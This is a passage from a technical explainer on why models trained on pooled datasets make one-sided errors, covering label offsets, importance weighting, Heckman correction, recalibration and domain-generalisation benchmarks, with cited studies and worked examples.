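We would expect this order, but the evidence for it is weak. At most of these hospitals, 5% to 10% of patients died, so a test set of 400 contains only about 20 to 40 deaths, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be chance. Across all pairs of hospitals, the correlation between the similarity measure and the change in AUC was only −0.30. The effect also depends on the model. At hospital 443, adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved a neural network.

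Testing transfer directly was a better way to predict which hospitals' data would help. Data that produced a good model for the target on its own also tended to help when added to the target's own data (correlation 0.47). This test requires labelled patients from the target, which anyone adding data to an existing training set already has.

In computer vision, Torralba and Efros measured how many images from another dataset a car detector needs to match the performance it gets from one image from the target dataset. For detecting cars in PASCAL, one car from SUN09 was worth 0.72 PASCAL cars, one from ImageNet 0.40 and one from LabelMe 0.26, while one from Caltech-101 was worth nothing.

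At such low rates, improving a detector takes a lot of outside data. Torralba and Efros estimated that a modest gain on PASCAL would take ten times its 1,250 training cars. Since each LabelMe car is worth only 0.26 PASCAL cars, that would take about 48,000 cars from LabelMe. The rates hardly changed when they added the outside images after using all of the original ones.

No image from another dataset was more useful for training than one of the target's own. With ImageNet as the target, a PASCAL car image was as useful as 0.88 ImageNet car images, more than twice the ratio for ImageNet car images with PASCAL as the target. But this ratio cannot fall below zero, so it cannot show when outside data do harm.

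### Recomputing every label by one method

If the labels were calculated, recalculating them all with the same settings can remove the offset from the labels themselves. While building OD9, Leguy and colleagues recalculated the molecules in QM9 and PC9 with the B3LYP functional and the 3-21G basis set, using computers lent by volunteers. They accepted a molecule only if the results from two volunteers agreed closely.

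After cleaning, 122,227 molecules from QM9 and 77,790 from PC9 remained. Merging the duplicates left 184,158. The complete OD9 has 435,032 molecules because it also includes 250,874 new ones that a program generated to increase diversity.

Recomputing the labels with the 3-21G basis set makes them consistent but generally less accurate, because 3-21G is smaller than the basis sets used for QM9 and PC9. Cleaning also removed the radicals, so training on the merged molecules would avoid conflicting labels but leave out some of PC9's most difficult chemistry.

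Converting old labels takes less computation than recomputing them. *Taming Multi-Domain, -Fidelity Data* (2024) describes a method called total energy alignment and tests it on two versions of QM9. Both versions use the PBE functional, but the programs that produced them treat the inner electrons and the basis set differently. Alignment reduced the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their energies from 0.616 eV to 0.099 eV. The remaining difference is about 2.3 kcal/mol, more than twice the error that chemists accept, and a model trained on both versions would have to average over it.

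Neither approach helps much with data that nobody can relabel. Radiologists could reread old X-rays by a common standard, but no one can repeat a drug assay if the compound or the exact conditions are lost.

### A separate term for each dataset

Another approach keeps the labels as they are and lets the model learn how the datasets differ. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, did this for image classifiers that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. For dataset i, the weights are

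w_i = w + Δ_i

where w is common to all datasets and Δ_i belongs to one of them. Training rewards w for classifying every image correctly and w_i for classifying dataset i correctly. It also penalises large values of Δ_i. A very strong penalty forces every Δ_i to zero, which gives ordinary pooling, and no penalty at all lets each dataset have its own independent weights.

These are average precision scores for recognising cars. Each pooled model used the training images of all four collections:

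| Tested on | Trained on that collection only | Ordinary pooling | Shared weights w | With the collection's own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL 2007 | 0.650 | 0.590 | 0.558 | 0.638 |
| LabelMe | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.998 |
| SUN09 | 0.597 | 0.549 | 0.568 | 0.603 |
| Mean | 0.743 | 0.699 | 0.709 | 0.742 |

Ordinary pooling lowered the score on all four collections, even though the model had seen all of each collection's own training images and many others. A linear classifier has the same problem as the straight line fitted to A and B. The separate terms reversed the drop in score but added almost nothing more, so pooling brought no real gain for these four collections.

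The benefit came on datasets that the model had not seen. Khosla and colleagues left out one dataset at a time and tested only the shared weights on it. Across five kinds of object, the shared weights beat ordinary pooling by 2.8% on average.

In the running example, the same idea is a flexible curve plus a constant for each dataset:

ŷ = g(x) + b_A for items in A, and g(x) + b_B for items in B

The overlap shows that b_B − b_A should be 0.2, and with that value the model fits both datasets exactly. Without an overlap, a flexible g could absorb the offset, and it would be impossible to separate the offset from g using the data alone.

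But the data don't determine g, because adding 0.1 to g and subtracting 0.1 from both constants leaves every prediction unchanged. A penalty on large constants selects b_A = −0.1 and b_B = +0.1, which makes the shared curve x² + 0.1. This curve is a compromise between the two labelling procedures and may not match a third. On a new dataset labelled like A, it is 0.1 too high.

### Telling the model where each label came from

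Some current interatomic potentials take the source of the labels as an input. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes one such commercial potential, trained on about 3 million structures with r²SCAN energies, 60 million with PBE energies, 6 million molecules calculated with a third functional, and a public dataset of molecules on surfaces. The network attaches a "calculation mode" to every atom's features. During training, the mode identifies the DFT settings used to calculate the label. Afterwards, the user chooses which settings the potential imitates.

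This works like the input z in the running example, except that the developers supply it instead of leaving the network to find a clue. The model no longer has to average conflicting labels, and it can still learn what all the datasets have in common.

The modes give different answers for the same material. For 1,100 crystals, the r²SCAN mode's formation energies differed from experiment by an average of 80 meV per atom, the same as for r²SCAN calculations, while the PBE mode's energies differed by 162 meV per atom. Each mode also reproduces the one-sided errors in its training labels. For the surface energies of eight metals, the PBE mode's predictions were too low by an average of 0.45 joules per square metre, and PBE calculations were too low by 0.43.

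A mode can also work for materials missing from its own data if the other modes' data cover them. In the first version of the potential, the data for the third functional covered mainly light organic elements and lacked metals such as lithium and sodium. According to Shinagawa and colleagues, that mode still gave physically reasonable results for structures with these metals, because the potential had learned about them from the PBE data.

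"Physically reasonable" is a weak test, and the running example shows why borrowing is risky. At x = 1.5, only B has a label, 2.45. To predict the label A would give there, the model can subtract the offset it learned in the overlap and get 2.25, which is correct because the offset is constant. If the offset grew with x, the same subtraction would give a wrong answer, and no example in A or B would reveal the error. The developers seem cautious about this, since they support the r²SCAN mode only for the 70 elements in the r²SCAN data, although the PBE data cover 96.

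The method also assumes that a new dataset has a known source. That is often true in materials science, where authors usually publish their DFT settings. If those settings match one of the modes, the user selects it. If they match none, every mode's labels are offset from those of the new dataset, and a user who chooses the nearest mode still does not know how large the offset is.

The model has no mode for a new hospital. Its user would have to treat the hospital as one of the old ones or average over them, and either choice is a guess about how the new hospital labels its patients. The user cannot tell from the inputs which choice is right, because the modes give different answers to the same input. To find out, the user has to compare the predictions with at least a few labels from the new hospital.

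## How can the cause be identified and the error corrected?

A few comparisons using labelled items from the target dataset can usually narrow down why a model's errors are mostly in one direction. Comparing the labels first makes sense because it doesn't involve the model.

### Reading the errors

Comparing the two labels of each item that appears in both datasets shows whether the datasets have a label offset. If they do, plotting the difference against the label shows whether the offset is constant, proportional or different for each item. The inputs of the matched items are worth checking too, since some molecules that QM9 and PC9 share have quite different geometries.

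The next step is to average the signed errors separately for shared and unshared target items. A model that fits its source well reproduces the source's label for a shared item, so its error there is roughly the offset with the sign reversed. If unshared items have the same offset, the difference between the two averages is the error due to missing coverage. A and B in the running example have no individual items in common, so a target item counts as shared if it has a close neighbour in the source. Most collections of images or patients need the same definition. With B's labels raised by 0.2, the mean signed error is −0.2 in the overlap and −1.2 outside it, so missing coverage accounts for −1.0 of the error outside the overlap.

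Then fit a straight line to the target items:

label = a + b × prediction

Fix the slope b at 1 first. The constant a is then the mean signed error with its sign reversed. After that, let the slope vary. A constant offset leaves it at 1, while predictions that are too bunched together give a slope above 1. For the line trained on A and tested on B with the same labelling, the fit is

label = 2.5 × prediction − 0.96

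The slope of 2.5 rules out a constant offset as the only cause. The constant is harder to interpret when the slope can vary, because it is the fitted label at a prediction of zero. Here it is negative even though the predictions are 0.67 too low on average.

The line has to predict labels from predictions. In simulations by Lee and Chen, doing the reverse, regressing ordinary least squares predictions on the true values, gave slopes from 0.335 to 0.837 on the training data, where nothing had shifted. These slopes were below 1 only because the inputs don't fully determine the label. Regressing the true values on the predictions gives a slope of exactly 1 on the same data.

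For classifiers, the same fit works on the log-odds scale. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tests a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The model ranked risk in 100 new patients as well as in the original data (AUC 0.718 against 0.708). The slope was 1.13, but the constant was −1.04, so the actual odds were about a third of the predicted odds. This looks like prior shift, but an unrecorded difference in treatment that lowered every patient's risk would give the same numbers.

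To look for a missing variable, researchers can sort the errors by recorded information that the model does not receive, such as the season, the scanner or the number of unpaired electrons. If the errors average above or below zero but centre on zero once the model receives the variable, its absence was probably the cause. When there are many candidates, researchers can train a second model to predict the errors from them, much as Li and colleagues did for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen compounds. Neither test can detect a variable that nobody recorded.

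| Pattern | Likely cause | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shared items have different labels, and the errors match the difference | Label offset | Matched items that are not really identical |
| Shared labels agree, and errors lean only far from the source data | Gap in coverage | An offset that affects only the unshared items |
| Shared labels agree, but errors lean even close to the source data | Missing variable or selection on the outcome | A model too simple to fit the overlap |
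| Slope above 1 on the source's test split as well as on the target | Regularisation or averaging | Noise in the labels when someone fits the line the wrong way round |
| Slope above 1 on the target only | A truth that gets steeper outside the source | A proportional label offset |

Several causes often occur together, as they did for QM9 and PC9, so a dataset can match more than one row.

### Splitting the loss of performance

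Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turned the comparison of shared and unshared items into a formula. Let L_S(x) be the average loss at input x with the source's labels and L_T(x) the average loss with the target's, where the loss is any measure of error for one item. The two can only be compared at inputs that both datasets contain. The method therefore defines a common distribution C, which is high only where both datasets have many items:

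c(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / [ p_S(x) + p_T(x) ]

Writing E for an average over a distribution, the change in loss splits into

E_T[L_T] − E_S[L_S] = ( E_C[L_S] − E_S[L_S] ) + E_C[L_T − L_S] + ( E_T[L_T] − E_C[L_T] )

The first term measures whether the inputs shared by both datasets are harder than the source's typical inputs. The middle term compares the two labellings on the same inputs, so it captures concept shift. The last term is the extra loss on inputs that are frequent in the target but rare or absent in the source.

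The formula holds for any average, including the mean signed error. In the running example with the offset of 0.2, the common distribution is uniform between 0.5 and 1. The terms are 0, −0.2 and −0.667, which add up to the −0.867 found earlier. But if B's labels were higher only above x = 1, the terms would be 0, 0 and −0.8. The method would then attribute the whole error to the inputs, because A has no labels above x = 1 to compare with B's.

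Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the datasets apart, which lets them estimate the terms without knowing the densities. For datasets of equal size, they weight each source item by the predicted probability that it came from the target, and each target item by the predicted probability that it came from the source. Items that clearly belong to one dataset therefore get almost no weight. The method needs labels for some target items, but fewer than training a new model would.

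These are their estimates for five cases, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Source and target | Harder common inputs | Changed relation | Inputs rare or absent in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, people up to 25 to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Employment, too many people up to 25 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
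| Satellite images, adversarial training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first case, the model predicted from census data whether a person had a job, but the researchers had withheld education. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. Leaving it out therefore made the relation between the other variables and employment appear to differ between the states. Once the researchers added education, the accuracy in Maryland of a model trained only on West Virginia data rose from 61% to 70%.

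In the second case, collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the third, the source already contained some older people, and giving them more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. This worked even though the last term was the largest. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and last terms is somewhat arbitrary, so a large last term doesn't prove that only new data will help.

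In the satellite cases, the inputs are a network's internal features. An adversarial training method called DANN teaches the network to predict labels from features that a classifier cannot trace to their dataset. DANN removed most of the loss due to changed inputs, but loss due to a changed relation between features and labels replaced it. The total loss fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 points, and accuracy on the target dataset did not improve.

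Matching the feature distributions of two datasets can force errors when their class proportions differ. Suppose 80% of source images and 20% of target images show farmland. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both datasets, any classifier that uses only those features labels the same share of each dataset as farmland, so its error rates on the two datasets must add up to at least 60%.

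An average can also hide a small group with a large loss. *Who experiences large model decay and why? (2025)* extends the analysis to test whether either kind of shift harms any subgroup above a chosen size, and then to identify which variables are responsible. Neither method can measure a change in the relation between inputs and outputs when the two datasets have no inputs in common.

### When datasets encode the same content differently

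DANN is one of many methods that try to stop a model from encoding which dataset an item came from. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) tests whether that is the right goal. The study applied eight representations, each a fixed way of turning a scan into a list of numbers, to 4,167 brain scans from 17 public datasets. One representation was a set of simple image statistics and the rest were neural networks, including one with random weights.

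The label was the scan type, one of four scanner settings that determine which tissues look bright. A linear classifier trained within a single dataset recognised it with a balanced accuracy between 0.84 and 0.97. (Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, so chance is 0.25.) When the classifier was trained on 16 datasets and tested on the seventeenth, accuracy fell to between 0.44 and 0.55 for six representations. It fell less for two networks with broad medical pretraining, to 0.72 for 3DINO and 0.69 for SAM-Med3D.

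The dataset a scan came from could also be predicted from each of the eight representations, with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.95, compared with 0.06 for guessing. But the prediction was most accurate with 3DINO, which also transferred best. It was less accurate with a randomly weighted version of 3DINO than with any of the eight, yet that version still transferred poorly. Information about the dataset therefore did not explain why representations failed to transfer.

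A small example shows what else could go wrong. Suppose each scan has two features, and the two scan types have these averages:

| Dataset | Type 1 | Type 2 | After subtracting the dataset's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) and (1, 0) |
| Q | (5, 3) | (7, 3) | (−1, 0) and (1, 0) |
| R | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, −1) and (0, 1) |

A classifier trained on P labels a sample type 2 if its first feature is above 1. It fails on Q because the whole dataset is shifted relative to P, and subtracting each dataset's mean fixes that. It also fails on R, but subtracting the mean does not help there because the types differ only in the second feature, which the classifier does not use.

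Luu and Tuchinov applied this centring test to the real features. Centring did not significantly change how well scan type transferred for any representation, even when they used the target's labels to find the best centre. The datasets therefore differed by more than a shift in their centres.

For each scan type, they then took the vector from the dataset's centre to that type's average and calculated its cosine with the corresponding average vector in the training datasets. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, as for P and Q, and 0 means they are perpendicular, as for P and R. Across 110 combinations of representation and held-out dataset, transfer tended to be better when the directions were more consistent (rank correlation 0.60).

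Some of that correlation is automatic, because the measure uses the held-out labels. A version calculated only from the training datasets still ranked the representations reasonably well by their transfer (0.69, from 11 points). However, consistent directions alone are not enough for good transfer. BrainIAC, a brain-specific network, had them but transferred poorly, because its representations of different scan types differed too little compared with the scatter within each type.

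### Why removing the dataset signal did not help

Luu and Tuchinov tried four methods of removing the dataset signal:

- INLP repeatedly finds a direction that separates the datasets and deletes it.
- LEACE deletes everything a linear classifier could use to identify the dataset, while changing the features as little as possible.
- CORAL rescales each dataset's features to match the mean and covariance of the training datasets.
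- Adversarial training transforms the features until a dataset classifier fails.

LEACE and CORAL removed most of the signal, and the other two removed less. None of the 32 combinations of method and representation significantly improved the transfer of scan type, and seven significantly worsened it. With only ten held-out datasets in each comparison, a small gain could have gone unnoticed, but almost all the changes were losses.

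This happened because the dataset signal and the scan type shared the same directions. In the example, any scan with a second feature of 2 must be from R and of type 2, so deleting that feature hides the dataset but also destroys the information about scan type in R. In the real data, LEACE lowered the accuracy of recognising scan type within the training datasets by 0.14 to 0.24 for the networks, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.05.

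CORAL fails for a slightly different reason. It would stretch R's first feature and shrink its second until their spreads matched P's, but the scan types would still differ only in the second feature, which the classifier does not use.

For the patient's sex, however, centring raised the transfer of the simple image statistics from 0.51 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, and CORAL raised it to 0.65. Part of the transfer failure therefore came from a shift between whole datasets, which alignment can correct. The test takes little enough compute to run before trying any alignment method.

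Changing how the scans were preprocessed improved scan-type classification more than any later correction did. The score for one network, MedicalNet, rose from 0.44 to 0.60 when Luu and Tuchinov scaled image brightness by percentiles instead of by mean and standard deviation. All of these results are for linear classifiers on fixed features, so training the networks further might give different results.

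### Importance weighting

If the inputs have shifted but each input keeps its label, training can give more weight to source items that are common in the target:

minimise Σ w(x_i) × loss_i

Here w is the density ratio described earlier, which researchers estimate from unlabelled target inputs. The method also needs the target's support to lie inside the source's, which is not the case for A and B. For a model trained on A, weighting amounts to throwing away the half of A below x = 0.5. The best line for the rest is

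ŷ = 1.5x − 0.54

After weighting, the model's mean signed error on B is −0.417, compared with −0.667 before. The average error in the overlap is zero, but two thirds of B has no counterpart in A, and the predictions there are 0.625 too low on average. The improvement also depends on the true function continuing to get steeper. With the alternative function that falls after x = 1, the same weighting would raise the mean signed error on B from +0.667 to +0.917.

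Weights can also waste data within the overlap. A common estimate of how many equally weighted items a weighted sample is worth is

effective number = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If one source item in a hundred has a weight of 50 and the rest have 0.5, the hundred items are worth about four.

A flexible model has less need of weights. If it can fit x² exactly, changing the weights does not change the answer. In large networks, weights can fail even when they are needed. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but by the end they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales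 the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

Once a network classifies every training item correctly, reducing the error on one item no longer means increasing it on another. In the formal account given in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021), training a linear classifier on separable classes moves it towards the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest items. Weighting an item by 3 is like including it three times, which does not move that boundary.

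Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the loss function is to blame and not the size of the network. The usual loss shrinks roughly as e^(−z), where z measures how confidently correct a prediction is. Since

w e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

a weight of 256 is equivalent to lowering z by only 5.5. As training continues and z keeps growing, that becomes negligible. If the loss shrinks as 1/z instead, a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing z by 256, and the effect never fades. With losses of this second kind, weighting gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than with the usual loss. The best weights in their theoretical analysis of prior shift were the cube of the standard ones, so the textbook formula isn't a safe default either.

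Estimating w remains difficult when items have many inputs. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift (2026)* estimates it from a smaller set of learned features and reports that this method had the highest average accuracy of four variants on six datasets. The method assumes that the learned features keep everything relevant to the label.

### Heckman's correction

Importance weighting cannot help when selection depends on the label in ways the inputs don't capture. The selected items with a given input x then have the wrong average label, and giving them more weight does not change that average.

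Heckman's method first fits a model of which items entered the dataset. This requires the inputs of the items that were left out, but not their labels. For each selected item, the model gives a value of λ, the quantity described earlier that grows as selection becomes less likely. The method then fits the label with λ as an extra input. To predict for the whole population, the user omits the λ term from the fitted model.

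This correction works reliably only if some variable affects selection but not the label. For example, if two loan officers receive applications at random and one is stricter, applicants with the same form have the same average risk whichever officer they get, but those the strict officer approves have met a higher standard. Comparing repayments between the officers therefore shows how selection distorts the outcome. Without such a variable, the correction term λ depends only on inputs that also predict the label. A flexible model can then absorb λ completely, and only the assumption that the errors follow a bell curve can separate the effect of selection from the inputs' own effect on the label.

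Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the method with neural networks on simulated data, in which hidden causes of selection and of the label had a correlation of 0.9. These are the results in the region where few items entered the dataset:

| Method | Average overestimate | Outcomes inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 0.441 | 64% |
| Importance weighting with the exact selection probabilities | 0.678 | 43% |
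| Heckman, with a variable that affects only selection | 0.002 | 89% |
| Heckman, without such a variable | 0.778 | 40% |

Weighting made the error worse because it emphasised items that had entered the dataset despite being unlikely to, and these had the most unusual labels. The simulation matched Heckman's assumptions, so 0.002 is close to a best case.

Howe also applied the method to published benchmark results, which authors report only for datasets of their choice. Howe had no variable that affected only the decision to report. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation went to its limit of 1 or −1, a standard sign that the data cannot determine it. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model (2023)* cites a simulation in which Heckman's method, used without a valid selection variable, did worse than ordinary regression on the biased data. The correction is probably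 not worth applying unless someone can name such a variable.

### Recalibration

The line fitted for diagnosis can also be used to correct the predictions, by replacing each one with a + b × prediction. This requires labelled target items and assumes that items with the same prediction need the same adjustment.

A constant alone needs very little data. Suppose the errors lean by m and have a standard deviation of s around that lean. An estimate from n labelled items is typically off by s/√n, so correcting with it reduces the squared lean on average when

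n > (s/m)²

With a lean of 2 and a spread of 5, seven labelled items are enough, provided they are a random sample of the target. Getting a random sample is usually harder than labelling it.

When the cause is a gap in coverage, correcting by a constant only moves the error. Adding 0.667 to the predictions for B brings the overall mean signed error to zero, but leaves a mean signed error of +0.667 in the overlap and −0.333 outside it. Fitting the slope as well lowers the MAE from 0.69 to 0.14 here. This improvement is specific to models with one input, where recalibrating the line is the same as refitting it to B.

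When a model has many inputs, recalibration can't repair a bad ranking. Li and colleagues report that ALIGNN's predictions had a correlation with the true energies of 0.7 for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. The best straight-line correction would therefore explain 49% of the variation for hydrogen and 81% for oxygen. That is a large improvement for hydrogen, where the uncorrected predictions did worse than a constant, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

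In medicine, the usual first step is to adjust the model's constant. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* compares several ways of updating a lung disease model for other regions and periods. The model's ranking remained reliable while its calibration varied, and adjusting only the constant performed consistently. Recalibration generally did not make predictions worse, even where it was unnecessary. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer prediction from blood samples, describes further options, such as adjusting the slope, re-estimating the effects of some or all inputs, and adding new inputs. Each of these requires data from more patients because it estimates more numbers.

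If the only cause is a known difference in class proportions, the prior-shift formula gives the correction constant without labelled target items. For energies with different zero points, the equivalent correction is one constant per chemical element.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can correct errors that differ between items with the same prediction. It relies on the new examples representing the part of the target where the model fails. Fifty well-chosen alloys greatly improved the random forest described earlier, and a single configuration reduced the softening of one potential.

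*Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (Qin, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even five labelled examples can help a model, which outlines organs in ultrasound images, adapt to a new setting. In the adaptation experiments, the largest relative gains came on cervical scans from China, the external dataset where the original model did worst.

Fine-tuning fits the model to the target dataset's labels whether the cause is a gap in coverage or a label offset. If it is an offset, the target's labels may be the less accurate ones. Comparing the labels of items that appear in both datasets before fine-tuning can reveal an offset, which helps avoid fitting the model to worse labels.

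### Training for stable features

All the corrections so far use some information from the target dataset. Many methods try to do without it by training on several source datasets and keeping only what they have in common. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, looks for features for which the same classifier is the best in every source dataset. The assumption is that a relation that holds in all the sources will also hold in an unseen dataset.

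Such methods have had a hard time beating ordinary pooled training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift (2025)* notes that several benchmarks have shown this when researchers tune ordinary training with equal care. Re-run results in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization (2026)* show how small and unstable the differences are. VLCS consists of four separate photo collections, and PACS of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each score is the average accuracy with one of the four parts held out:

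| Method | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | 74.5 | 84.1 |
| CORAL | 75.6 | 82.9 |
| A variant of invariant risk minimisation (IB-IRM) | 76.4 | 82.0 |

The two special methods did slightly better than pooled training on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other. Earlier published scores for CORAL were 78.8 and 86.2, so the gap between two runs of the same method was larger than the gap between methods.

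How researchers choose among trained models also matters. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching (2025)* reports that its method, which makes the training signals from different sources agree, beat ordinary training on every real dataset tested. But the researchers selected models using validation data from the target distribution, which nobody has for a truly new dataset.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks under matched conditions and chose models using only the sources. Their tasks combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. These are average accuracies when the networks trained on several sources and the test used another dataset or condition:

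| Task | Ordinary pooled training | Best special method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Faults in motors | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in speech and video | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the special methods bring only marginal gains and that none is consistently the best. The method with the highest score on kitchen actions came last on motor faults. Their results are slightly more favorable than that summary, since MOOSA, which adds training tasks such as reconstructing one kind of signal from another, had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten multi-source comparisons. Even so, more than half of the gap to a model trained on the target remained for all four tasks in the table.

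### Testing so that the failure shows

Mixing datasets before splitting them into training and test sets hides most of these problems. A better test trains the model on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each has been left out once. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning (2026)*, a classifier scored 93.0% when every medical centre contributed to both training and test sets. When one centre was left out at a time, the average fell to 76.7%, and scores for individual centres ranged from 61.0% to 89.0%. That range is more useful than the average to a user at a new centre.

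Related items must also go in the same part of the split. The same guide describes a test in which accuracy fell from 95.0% to 81.5% when both eyes of each patient were kept together. Qin and colleagues found a similar problem in a public dataset of thyroid scans, whose official split puts frames from the same videos in both the training and test sets. A model trained on that dataset alone scored 98.5 on its test set, ten points more than their general model, apparently by memorising near-duplicates.

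Accuracy alone is hard to compare between held-out datasets, because a label can be much more common in one than in another. *Beyond the Fold (2026)* argues for holding out whole datasets when testing models that recognise facial movements. One of the movements appears in 59% of the frames in one collection and 1% in another, where a model that never detected it would be 99% accurate.

Reporting the mean signed error alongside the MAE for each held-out dataset shows whether the model's predictions are too high or too low on average. Each dataset needs its own figure because errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall average. If some items also appear in the training data, separate figures for shared and unshared items also give the first clue to the cause.

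Developers who use the held-out datasets to choose between models need another dataset for the final test. Leaving out a dataset tests only for differences that exist within the collection. If every dataset in it uses the same DFT settings, even excellent held-out results don't measure how well the model predicts labels from another functional.
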